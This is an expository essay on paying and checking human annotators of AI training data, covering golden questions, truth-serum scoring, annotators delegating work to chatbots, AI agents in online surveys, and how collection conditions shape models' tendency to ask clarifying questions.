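A company usually can't see how much care an annotator takes. Economists study this problem with principal-agent models, in which one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) but cannot observe the agent's effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, apply such a model to preference data. Their annotator either considers a comparison carefully or flips a coin. If η is the share of comparisons that get careful attention, and p is the chance that a careful person prefers reply A, then

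P(annotator picks A) = ηp + (1 − η)/2

With p at 0.8 and η at 0.7, the annotator picks A 71% of the time. The company wants a high η but sees only the choices.

Companies commonly compare an annotator's choices with an expert's. This works badly when careful people disagree. If careful people split 60 to 40 on which of two replies is better, a careful annotator agrees with a careful expert only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 50% for someone flipping a coin. Liu and colleagues instead propose repeating items to check whether annotators give the same answer each time, though someone who always picks the longer reply would pass.

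The company must also decide how its checks determine pay. It can pay a fixed bonus to everyone who reaches a pass mark, or make pay rise steadily with measured quality. Liu and colleagues compare each scheme with an ideal in which the company can see quality directly. With n checked items, the loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n when pay rises steadily, but more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), with a pass mark. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss to about a quarter with steadily rising pay and to a little under half with a pass mark. These theoretical rates rest on assumptions, such as that annotators dislike risk and know how the contract works.

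Golden questions are another way to check annotators' work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives two requirements for them. Their right answers should be highly certain, so that a wrong answer indicates carelessness rather than unusual taste. They should also look like the rest of the work, so that annotators can't recognise them and be careful only on those.

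The researchers used a reward model to help choose golden questions from preference data, then tested them on paid Prolific participants. The golden questions were better at revealing participants' behavior than a traditional survey check, in which an instruction hidden in the text tells the reader to give a particular answer. Someone can pass the traditional check by scanning for odd instructions, without comparing the replies.

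However, golden questions test annotators on comparisons where almost everyone should agree, while a company learns most from their opinions on comparisons where people disagree. If a reward model is used to choose the questions and it has learned to favour long replies, some of its confident answers may be wrong, and annotators who read carefully could fail the check.

Demonstrations are harder to check this way because a written answer has no single correct version. The company has to rely on a reviewer's opinion, or on a rubric that sets out somebody's opinion in advance.

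### When agreement pays better than candour

All of these checks except self-consistency reward annotators for agreeing with a reviewer, an expert, the author of a golden question or the other annotators. Agreement is a good sign that an annotator has marked a spelling mistake correctly, but on a question such as whether a warm reply is patronising, rewarding it can give annotators a reason to hide what they think.

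A bonus for matching the answer of a randomly chosen colleague can reward annotators for hiding their opinions. If an annotator finds a reply patronising but expects 70% of colleagues to like it, they can expect a 30% chance of the bonus for answering honestly and a 70% chance for pretending to like the reply. If everyone in the minority reasons this way, the data will show a consensus that doesn't exist, and the company may take the high agreement as proof of quality. The threat of losing money for disagreeing influences people. Of the four performance-based schemes that Shaw and colleagues tried, the only one that clearly changed results penalised workers whose answers differed from other people's.

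Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, devised a scoring method meant to remove this pressure. People give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Say that 30% of annotators call the reply patronising, when the group had predicted 15%, and the other 70% like it, when the group had predicted 85%. One part of the score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share:

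patronising: ln(0.30 / 0.15) ≈ 0.69

likeable: ln(0.70 / 0.85) ≈ −0.19

The minority answer scores higher here. The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who finds the reply patronising will therefore tend to expect "patronising" to be a more common answer than the group predicts, and can expect to score highest by giving it. This holds if the other annotators also answer honestly.

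*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Jurca and colleagues, 2014) tested a related bonus against biases that many workers share, which a company can't remove by hiring more workers. In experiments, the bonus corrected these biases and raised accuracy by up to 80%. But accuracy can be measured only where there is a right answer, and bonuses of this kind had had limited success in practice by 2015. They are also hard to explain to annotators, and they work only if annotators believe that honest answers earn more.

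### Does paying people spoil their work?

These schemes all depend on a company being able to add to an annotator's motivation. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) argues that relying on money can destroy the motivation that makes the data valuable.

They propose to judge data quality by naturalness, meaning how far the data shows people behaving authentically in their routine activities. Wikipedia and Reddit are their main examples of places where unpaid people produce valuable data. They take as a premise that external rewards can crowd out intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. They then argue that as this motivation fades, platforms raise pay and tighten control, and contributors respond by working as efficiently as they can and taking shortcuts. They conclude that developers who rely only on money risk making the data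 worse, and that developers should design tasks people want to do. They accept small payments as a way of getting people started.

Naturalness, like ecological validity, is separate from accuracy, so it is a doubtful measure of quality. Wikipedia's editors are unpaid, but they write to a house style and remove one another's work when it breaks the rules. This review may account for some of Wikipedia's quality, yet Santy and colleagues' argument implies that review should be distrusted in a paid setting.

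The evidence for crowding out dates back to an experiment published by Lepper, Greene and Nisbett in 1973. They took preschool children who already enjoyed drawing and promised some of them a reward for it. The others received a surprise reward or none. Once the rewards stopped, the children who had been promised one spent about half as much of their free time drawing as the others did. The drawings they had made for the promised reward were also slightly worse. This second result is more relevant to annotation, because nobody expects annotators to continue after the pay stops.

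Psychologists have disagreed since the 1990s about the wider evidence on whether rewards reduce intrinsic motivation. Cameron and Pierce's 1994 meta-analysis of about 100 experiments found that they did not in general, though promised material rewards could reduce it when people received them simply for taking part. Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 experiments in 1999 and found that promised material rewards reduced intrinsic motivation more broadly. Part of the disagreement was about whether to include dull tasks. Rewards did little to reduce people's interest in those tasks, presumably because they had little interest to begin with.

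This supports the obvious reply to Santy and colleagues that few people would compare chatbot answers about tax forms for pleasure. If nobody would do the work unpaid, pay has little intrinsic motivation to reduce. The reply is less convincing for the lawyers and scientists AI companies now recruit, since some probably enjoy explaining their subject. A 2014 meta-analysis by Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford also partly supports Santy and colleagues. It found that intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of people's work, while incentives better predicted its quantity.

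Experiments on crowdwork offer less support. Mason and Watts found that higher pay led people to do more work, but did not find that it made the work better or worse. Santy and colleagues nevertheless cite them for the view that higher pay leads to better contributions. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, higher pay did improve the work. The best evidence that pay can make work worse concerns very small sums. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which students did worse on IQ questions when offered a tiny bonus than when offered none, though a large enough bonus improved their scores.

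Most of these experiments lasted only minutes, whereas Santy and colleagues describe a decline over time. Beck and colleagues' study is a better test of that decline because its participants had typically completed 523 earlier tasks on Prolific. Some still sent the researchers messages that expressed intrinsic motivation, and many spent longer on each screen than expected. Doing many paid tasks had evidently not made all of them indifferent to the work, although people who lost interest may have left the platform.

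### Volunteers, prizes and leaderboards

Several projects have collected training data for chatbots without paying for each item. In OpenAssistant, an open project from 2023, more than 13,500 volunteers wrote messages as both the user and the assistant and rated one another's work. They produced about 161,000 messages in 35 languages. Volunteers earned points and a place on a leaderboard.

The same year, the software company Databricks collected about 15,000 prompts and responses from more than 5,000 of its employees for its model Dolly. It ran a contest with a prize for the top 20 contributors and updated the leaderboard every night. Employees could choose which of their colleagues' questions to answer, and the company asked them to pick ones they could reasonably be expected to answer correctly. Annotators who are assigned prompts may not have that choice. A dataset made with it should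 contain fewer bluffed answers, but also fewer questions that nobody at a software company feels able to answer.

Aya, a project led by the research arm of the AI company Cohere, published about 204,000 prompts and responses in 2024. Nearly 3,000 volunteers from 119 countries wrote or edited them in 65 languages. Many of these languages would have been hard to cover through ordinary data companies, so appealing to people's interest in their own language can be an effective way to collect data.

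Unpaid annotators still have incentives. A leaderboard that counts contributions rewards speed, as a piece rate does, but with status instead of money. It also encourages a few enthusiasts to do a large share of the work. Contributions to OpenAssistant were very uneven, and some of Aya's languages depended on a handful of people. When a few people write much of a dataset, their personal habits can show up in it, as happened with OpenBookQA.

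Volunteers are also an unusual group. In a survey of OpenAssistant contributors, 89% were male and the median age was 26. Dolly's contributors all worked for one company. InstructGPT's paid annotators were a narrow group as well, but a company that pays can recruit people from the missing groups instead of relying on whoever volunteers.

Nobody seems to have compared answers from paid and unpaid people who were given the same prompts and guidelines, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between these collections and commercial ones is due to pay.

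### Conditions outside the experiments

In most of these experiments, people did one short task and knew what it paid. Regular annotators describe less orderly work. The Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median number of paid hours was 29 a week. About a quarter of the workers spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits eight hours unpaid earns $11.76 an hour, counting the wait.

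Many of these workers are given an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those workers said it was often too short to complete the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The union also lists unclear evaluation metrics as a problem. A worker in this position is paid by the hour but has much the same reason to hurry as one paid per task, and has to guess which mistakes will make them lose access to work.

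This testimony comes from a small group, was gathered by organisations that campaign on workers' behalf, and doesn't measure the quality of anyone's work. Still, annotators are well placed to know when they lacked the time to read something properly. Their complaints also suggest that a bonus would often be the wrong remedy, because it doesn't provide training and helps little if the time limit is too short for extra effort.

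Outsiders often can't tell what incentives a dataset's annotators had. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 research papers on language technology. The share of tasks for which the papers did not mention whether annotators were paid fell from 62.5% in 2018–2021 to 36.7% in 2022–2025, while the share with a specific pay amount rose from 18.1% to 31.8%. The model's answers matched the researchers' final labels about 80% of the time, and the researchers warn that their way of choosing papers may make reporting look better than it is.

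Even a specific pay rate may reveal little about how long annotators worked. Researchers who pay $1 for an item they expect to take ten minutes can report a rate of $6 an hour even if their annotators spent only four minutes on each item.

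## Annotators who hand the work to a language model

An annotator who finishes a ten-minute item in four minutes may have hurried, or may have had a chatbot write the answer. Piece rates reward both, but a reviewer can often spot a hurried answer because it is thin or wrong. The chatbot's answer may be accurate, complete and better than anything the annotator could have written. Aung (2026), in *Generative AI and the changing meaning of survey responses*, describes the same change in health surveys, where researchers have long had to allow for poor memory and inattention. Respondents can now use AI to produce answers that are coherent and often highly accurate.

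An answer written by a language model is not evidence of how a person writes, whereas even a careless human answer shows how somebody writes in a hurry. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) gives the example of a survey about shampoo, which an AI agent can answer fluently and at length even though it has never used shampoo.

### From polishing to full delegation

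Annotators can hand over some or all of the work. Some write their own advice to the tenant and ask a chatbot to polish the grammar. Others paste in the question and submit the chatbot's answer, perhaps after reading it. Someone who uses an agent, a program that can operate a web browser by itself, may never see the question. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuum from partial to full delegation, with no clear cut-offs.

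The advice in a polished draft is still the annotator's, including any decision to ask how early the tenant is leaving, but the phrasing may not be. The draft is therefore reasonable evidence of what people advise but poor evidence of how they phrase it. A reader usually can't tell from the final text whether a chatbot polished it or wrote all of it, so *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) counted both as AI use. The paper mentions interviews with 17 study participants who used chatbots to polish answers rather than create them, though people have an obvious motive to describe their habits that way.

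Chatbots may also influence annotators who do the work themselves. Rilla and colleagues cite evidence that people's spoken language has changed since ChatGPT came out, and an annotator who reads chatbot replies all day may well start to write like a chatbot.

### Four estimates, 2023 to 2025

Around June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West repeated an older Mechanical Turk task for their paper *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Workers condensed a medical abstract to about 100 words, this time for $1. The original researchers wanted to know what information gets lost when people summarise, so even a good summary from a chatbot would have been useless to them.

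Veselovsky and his co-authors trained a classifier on the old summaries and on new ones from ChatGPT. It labelled 21 of the 46 summaries they collected, or 46%, as AI-written, and rated 15 of them, or 33%, at least 98% likely to be AI-written. Because there were so few summaries, the margins of error reach down to 20% for the lower estimate and up to 61% for the higher one. The classifier flagged none of the five summaries that people had typed without pasting anything, which suggests that false alarms were rare, though five is a small sample. The task was also unusually tempting to delegate because it was laborious for people and easy for a chatbot.

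In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues moved the task to Prolific for *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). They estimated that around 30% of people given no instructions about AI used it. They then randomly assigned another 720 people to nine combinations of requests and obstacles meant to discourage AI use. Estimated use was 27.6% among people who got neither, and 15.9% among those who were directly asked not to use AI and saw the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy the text. Asking people more gently to use their own words made little difference. Of 31 people whose behaviour strongly indicated AI use, only 11 admitted using ChatGPT when asked.

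The third estimate, 45%, is the share of participants in a Prolific pilot study by Rilla and colleagues who copied or pasted anything on a page with an open question. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the article, described up to 45% of submissions as evidently AI-mediated, but the published article treats copying and pasting only as a possible sign of AI use. Some answers left little doubt that AI was involved, such as one containing "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But people also copy a word to look it up, or paste in something they wrote elsewhere. In the main study, which blocked pasting and added checks for bots, 4.7% tried to copy or paste.

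Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in July and August 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for AI use, based on copy-and-paste patterns and participants' own admissions, but had no independent way to confirm who had used AI. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together, and the 49 responses from that platform may not be independent.

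Xu and Malkin's two figures average about 46%, which is wrong for both platforms. Averaging all four studies would make even less sense because they counted different things. A classifier detects text that resembles a chatbot's, whereas a count of pasting includes people who pasted their own words. Across the groups in which Xu and Malkin allowed pasting, 31% of people copied or pasted at least once, but the researchers flagged only 23% as likely AI users.

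The reported rate of AI use also depends on how researchers ask. In a 2024 sample from Prolific, 34% of people said they used AI to answer open-ended survey questions. When Xu and Malkin asked 150 people on Prolific about the survey they had just finished, nobody said yes. The tasks also differed. Without information about the annotator, a chatbot can summarise an abstract but can't report how that person feels about drones. A company that wanted a rate for its own annotators would have to measure it on its own tasks.

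### Good answers that resemble one another

In the 2023 study on Prolific, the summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written were better by the researchers' measure, keeping 40.1% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for those labelled as human-written. They were also more alike, with a similarity score of 45.6% compared with 27.1%. A reviewer who reads one summary at a time wouldn't notice this similarity, just as they wouldn't notice phrasing copied from instructions.

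Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Among the 46 people suspected of using AI, 16 chose a scientist, and Alan Turing's name came up six times. Only one of the other 153 people chose a scientist, while about 40% named somebody they knew, such as a late relative. Asked how drone operators should handle their data, suspected AI users typically raised four themes in 31 words, and the others raised one theme in 12. The suspected AI users' answers still resembled one another more closely. These users also asked for the data to be deleted much less often (11% against 30%). A company might prefer the longer answers if it wants thoroughness, but it would learn more about what people care about most from the short ones.

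Some of this contrast may reflect differences between platforms rather than AI use. Of the 46 suspected users, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 people came from Prolific. The 2023 summaries don't have this problem because everyone was on Prolific.

### The dispute over scale

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that took surveys under invented identities. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions researchers use to catch people who aren't reading. Westwood acknowledged that nobody had precisely measured how often AI agents take surveys.

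In February 2026, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) extended the warning to psychology experiments in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* They suggested, partly from response times, that bots might already have entered one of their own Prolific datasets. Chetverikov (2026) replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual response times do not imply bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but kept the warning and presented videos of bots completing three typical experiments.

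In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that the warnings conflate three things: people who get AI help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain accounts on a platform with no human involved. Evidence for either of the first two doesn't establish the third, because platforms such as Prolific verify devices and track accounts over time. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply, and two of its five authors have worked for or advised Prolific. The distinction is still sound, and it helps explain why later counts disagree.

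Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers one of these counts, a Prolific-funded study of 13 companies led by Prolific employee Andrew Gordon. Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to its checking tool. In October, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published a more open test in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave the same survey to 211 people in person, to various AI agents, and to people on seven platforms.

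| Study | Flagged on Mechanical Turk | Flagged elsewhere | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | 83.7% | 8% on Prolific | Patterns of copying and pasting, or admitting AI use |
| Gordon's study, described by Retraction Watch | About 16% | Under 1% across 12 companies | Prolific's own checking tool |
| Zhang and colleagues | 41% | 6% to 20% on six platforms | Failing any of five tests for AI agents |

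Xu and Malkin's method detects people who paste in a chatbot's answers. Zhang and colleagues were looking for AI agents, and say their tests may miss people who only use AI to improve their own answers. Some flagged responses may not involve a language model. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the flagged responses in his study were poor, whereas chatbots given the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. He therefore suspects that old-fashioned scripts produced the flagged responses. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an investigation that traced apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money.

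False alarms matter most when the rate is low. Researchers can correct for them with

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of AI users caught − false-alarm rate)

In Zhang and colleagues' study, 2.4% of the people tested in person failed, and every commercial agent given simple instructions failed. If the tests catch all agents, the 6% failure rate on Prolific implies that about 3.7% of participants there were agents, or (6 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4). The gap between 6% and 2.4% could also be due to chance. Tchernichovski and Jacoby therefore overstate the result when they say the study confirmed significant penetration by AI bots on all the platforms. The same correction lowers the Mechanical Turk figure only slightly, from 41% to 39.5%. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so the highest rates may soon matter less.

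Low rates may also depend on cost. Zhang and colleagues had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests. It escaped detection, but completing each survey cost $6.23 and paid only $1. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, question whether cost will remain a deterrent. They tried nine agents on one survey, and those built entirely from free, downloadable parts had no usage fees and performed competitively with commercial ones. The researchers have not shown that anyone could profit from this at scale, but they conclude that present rates are a poor guide to future risk. All nine agents differed from people most clearly in their free-text answers, which is mildly encouraging for companies that buy demonstrations, though nobody had tuned these agents to write like people.

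### Contractors who train chatbots

These studies cover surveys and short tasks. The public evidence on professional training work is mostly testimony. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. One shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor told Cox that they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work.

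Mercor, which hired two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. An internal document Cox obtained extends the ban to reviewers, who may not even use AI translation or the writing assistant Grammarly. It also tells them not to rely on AI-detection software, so they have to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work themselves.

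One contractor said that people get dismissed for AI use "all the time", and that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". Together with the letter and Mercor's statement, this is good evidence that some contractors break the ban and that companies enforce it, but it doesn't show how many contractors use AI. On a project with 10,000 contractors, for example, 500 dismissals could mean that 500 people used AI and reviewers caught them all, or that 5,000 used it and reviewers caught one in ten. Some of the 500 might have written their own work in a style that looked suspicious. People who talk to a reporter about AI use are also unlikely to be typical of the workforce.

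We can't infer how often contractors use chatbots from the survey figures. Contractors have more to lose than someone earning $1.25 for a survey about drones, and reviewers read their work. But their tasks take longer, and many consist of the explanatory writing that chatbots do well. The temptation must also vary between projects, since a chatbot is much less help to a contractor whose job is to find questions that chatbots get wrong.

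A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either ignored the responses and chose at random or purposely chose the worst one. They weren't sure it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

Arithmetic partly supports that doubt. Suppose 80% of careful annotators prefer reply A to reply B. If 10% of annotators choose at random, A's share drops to 77%. If 10% always choose the reply they think is worse, it drops to 74%. Deliberately choosing the worse reply therefore lowers A's share twice as much as guessing does, but A keeps its lead unless at least half the annotators do it.

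This protection is weaker when only one person judges each comparison, as with most of InstructGPT's, and when few other comparisons cover the same subject. Golden questions should expose a saboteur who doesn't recognise them. Repeating items would catch only the random choices. One anonymous admission shows that sabotage happens, but we can't estimate from it how often.

### What a ban costs

Preventing AI use can make the collected answers worse. In the 2023 experiment on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues compared summaries that the classifier had labelled as human. Those from people directly asked not to use AI kept 6.2% fewer of the essential keywords than those from people who weren't asked. The request may not have made anyone write worse. Without it, the classifier could have mislabelled more AI-written summaries as human, which would have raised that group's average.

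When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 people on Mechanical Turk, they judged 29.4% of the responses to be low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, or "traffic jam" in reply to one about data policies. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. The restriction evidently did not make people who wanted to finish quickly write with care. Xu and Malkin didn't test it on Prolific, but they suspect it would work better there.

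How much this loss of quality matters depends on what a developer wants the model to learn. If the aim is to state correctly how much notice a tenant owes, it matters little who drafted the sentence. A contractor who checks a chatbot's draft against the law may even produce a better demonstration than one who writes from memory. But submitting the draft unchecked adds nothing, and as Veselovsky and colleagues pointed out in their first study, the buyer could have prompted a model directly for less money. Developers often train on model-written text deliberately, but then they know which model wrote it and can decide how much to include.

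If the aim is to learn how people explain things or which reply they prefer, lower measured quality may be an acceptable tradeoff, and sometimes it isn't a loss. A person who leaves half the keywords out of a summary may be showing what they thought was important. A chatbot's choice between two replies may be sensible, but it doesn't show what the annotator prefers.

A company could allow AI on some tasks and ask annotators to say when they used it and for what. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all AI use as cheating, and note that stricter measures may make people more reluctant to admit it. If a company immediately removes anyone caught using AI, a contractor who had a chatbot tidy one paragraph has as much reason to keep quiet as one who had it write everything, so the company can't tell which drafts it might have accepted.

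## What models pick up from the data

A training file doesn't record the conditions people worked under, such as pay and time limits, so a model trained to imitate the file learns a blend of all the ways they worked.

### What a perfect imitator would copy

Let x be a prompt, y a response and c the collection conditions, including whether a chatbot wrote the response. A share p(c|x) of the responses to x came from conditions c, and people working under those conditions submit y with probability q(y|x,c). The model gives y the probability π(y|x). In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model to minimize the average of −log π(y|x) over the collected responses, which is low when the model gives those responses high probability.

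The conditions c don't appear in the penalty, so all that matters is how often each response follows the prompt in the file as a whole. Adding up over the conditions, that share is

m(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) q(y|x,c)

The average penalty for the prompt, −Σ m(y|x) log π(y|x), has two parts. One is the unpredictability of the responses themselves, which no change to the model can reduce. The other is a measure of the gap between m and π, which is zero only when they are equal. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the mixture:

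π*(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) q(y|x,c)

Suppose that people who hear "How do I tell my landlord I'm moving out early?" ask a clarifying question 30% of the time in ordinary conversation, but 3% of the time in a paid task that allows only one reply. A model trained on the paid replies gets its lowest average penalty, 0.135, by asking 3% of the time (using natural logarithms and counting only whether it asks). The penalty would be 0.148 if the model asked 1% of the time and 0.382 if it asked 30% of the time, so training penalizes it more for asking as often as people ordinarily do than for hardly ever asking.

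Adding more paid replies leaves the target at 3%. If a tenth of the data came from ordinary talk, the target would rise to 5.7% (0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 30%). To raise it to 15%, ordinary talk would have to make up 44% of the data.

The formula describes an ideal imitator with unlimited data. In practice, fine-tuning is brief and starts from a model that has already seen a great deal of ordinary conversation, so some earlier habits may survive. The mixture can also differ between prompts. If the prompts annotators invent differ recognisably from real users' prompts, a model could learn to ask 3% of the time after annotator-style prompts and more often after user-style ones. Developers could also label each item with the conditions under which it was produced, which would let the model learn each habit separately.

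### What reviewers remove

Reviewers can change the mix of responses in the training data even when every annotator writes naturally. Suppose annotators ask a clarifying question 30% of the time, and reviewers accept 80% of direct answers but only 40% of questions, because questions can look like unfinished work. Out of 100 responses, reviewers accept 12 questions and 56 answers, so questions make up 17.6% of the training data. If annotators had asked only 3% of the time, the same reviewers would have reduced the share to 1.5%.

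*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) found a similar tilt against questions in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset in which models both wrote and judged the responses. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred responses and 18.4% of the rejected ones. Given equal numbers of preferred and rejected responses, a response with a question was preferred about 43% of the time, compared with 51% for one without. Human reviewers might choose differently, but training on this data pushes a chatbot slightly away from asking questions.

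### Checking that you have understood

People in conversation check that they understand each other by asking what the other person meant, saying "I see", or asking to hear more. Linguists call these grounding acts. To compare people and chatbots, Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations each from collections of emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then used GPT-4 to find the clarifying questions, acknowledgements and follow-up questions in both the human and the GPT-3.5 messages.

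The paper reports that the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act, an average of the reductions for follow-up questions (64.3%), acknowledgements (83.4%) and clarifying questions (84.8%). The rates in the paper's own table give different reductions. Averaged over the three collections, they are about 48%, 76% and 95%, in the same order, or 73% overall. The reductions also vary widely between collections. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers (11.6% of messages against 12.0%). In emotional support, it asked them less than half as often as people and never asked a clarifying question.

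The human figures also depend on how the conversations were collected. Crowdworkers held the support and persuasion conversations, and the supporters, who had first taken a tutorial on giving support, asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages. Paid workers evidently ask plenty of questions when someone is there to answer, so if demonstrations contain few questions, the single-reply format is a likelier cause than the pay.

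The researchers used the emotional support conversations to find which training stage was responsible. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model, on model-written conversations, and then trained it on UltraFeedback using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They also tested versions of another open model, Llama 7B, that other researchers had trained on human feedback with either DPO or PPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

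| Who wrote the message | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral, fine-tuned, then DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama, pretrained only | 15.6% | 15.3% | 3.0% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 15.2% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama, fine-tuned, then DPO | 11.2% | 16.1% | 2.1% |
| Llama, fine-tuned, then PPO | 12.1% | 14.1% | 2.6% |

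Supervised fine-tuning did not help. Mistral's agreement with people about when to use each act showed no trend during fine-tuning, and Llama's rates changed little. However, the Mistral experiment provides no direct evidence about paid demonstrations, because people didn't write the fine-tuning data.

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training erodes grounding. Their table supports this for follow-up questions, which became rarer in every case. But Mistral produced more acknowledgements after DPO than people did, and its clarifying questions doubled, though they were very rare to begin with. Llama asked slightly more clarifying questions after PPO than before. The models' agreement with people about when to use each act fell in every case. For Mistral's acknowledgements, it dropped from 0.27 to 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

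How often a model asks questions is much easier to change than when it asks them. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask questions and show empathy, it asked follow-up questions in 42% of messages, well above the human rate. Its agreement with people about when to ask follow-up questions doubled to 0.26, but its agreement about when to ask clarifying questions stayed no better than chance.

### Learning from other people's conversations

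Models may find it hard to learn when to ask a clarifying question because a transcript doesn't record why anyone asked. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024) compares a model trained on recorded dialogue to an overhearer, who hears the words but can't interrupt and doesn't know what the speakers already understood. For example, a person who is told that magpies are building a nest outside might ask "Building what?" because they didn't hear the word "nest". The transcript would include the question but wouldn't show that the listener had missed a word.

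Researchers ran a small pilot with a game in which one player describes a picture and the other rebuilds it from clip art. Three annotators read 90 moments from past games and decided at each one whether to ask for clarification. The original players had asked in half of them. The annotators asked in between 36% and 85% of cases, and agreement among them was only 0.10, where 0 is chance. It dropped to 0.02 when the researchers counted the original player as a fourth annotator. On a measure that combines misses and false alarms, the annotators averaged 0.51 at matching the original player's decisions, while asking every time would have scored 0.67.

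The experiment covered only 90 moments and three people, so the exact figures mean little. But it suggests that a model could ask as often as people do and still ask at the wrong moments, because the file also leaves out the listener's confusion. The annotators were in the same position as someone writing a demonstration for an imaginary tenant.

A related problem is that annotators usually compare two possible next replies, so they weigh a finished answer against a clarifying question without seeing what the question would lead to. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) instead judged a question by what happened after the user replied. They simulated several users who typed the same ambiguous query but wanted different answers. Each user replied to the model's question, the model answered, and the question ranked higher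 if more of the users got the answer they wanted.

A Llama 2 model trained this way scored 32.8 out of 100 for how well its final answers matched what users wanted. The same model scored 28.3 when an ordinary reward model ranked its questions, and about 21 when it answered straight away. With Llama 3, using the ordinary reward model led to a slightly lower score than no preference training (30.9 against 31.5), while the new method scored 36.5.

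These gains may not carry over fully to real people. The simulated users knew the right answer, and although the researchers removed replies that contained it, subtler hints could have remained. Scores also rose on questions with only one meaning, where there was nothing to clarify. The best version asked a question every time, which would annoy most people. A version that could choose whether to ask scored 24.3, still higher than the score for answering straight away.

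In more recent tests, models also seldom asked for clarification by default. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, the newest of them GPT-4.1, a thousand questions, including ambiguous ones such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. Most models recognised well over half of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, though they also flagged many clear ones. When the models were asked to answer the same questions, none requested clarification more than about 5% of the time. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards helpful-looking answers, but they did not train any models to test this. Instructing a model to answer a question also discourages it from asking for clarification.

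In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write that current assistants ask clarifying questions more often. Their experiment with 180 people suggests that this has a drawback. Participants used a chatbot for decisions such as choosing a smart lock, and the chatbot asked half of the participants two questions before making a recommendation. Those participants were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the chatbot had asked about. Asking more clarifying questions can make a chatbot sound more like a careful listener without making its advice more reliable.

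### "Delve" and the taste of raters

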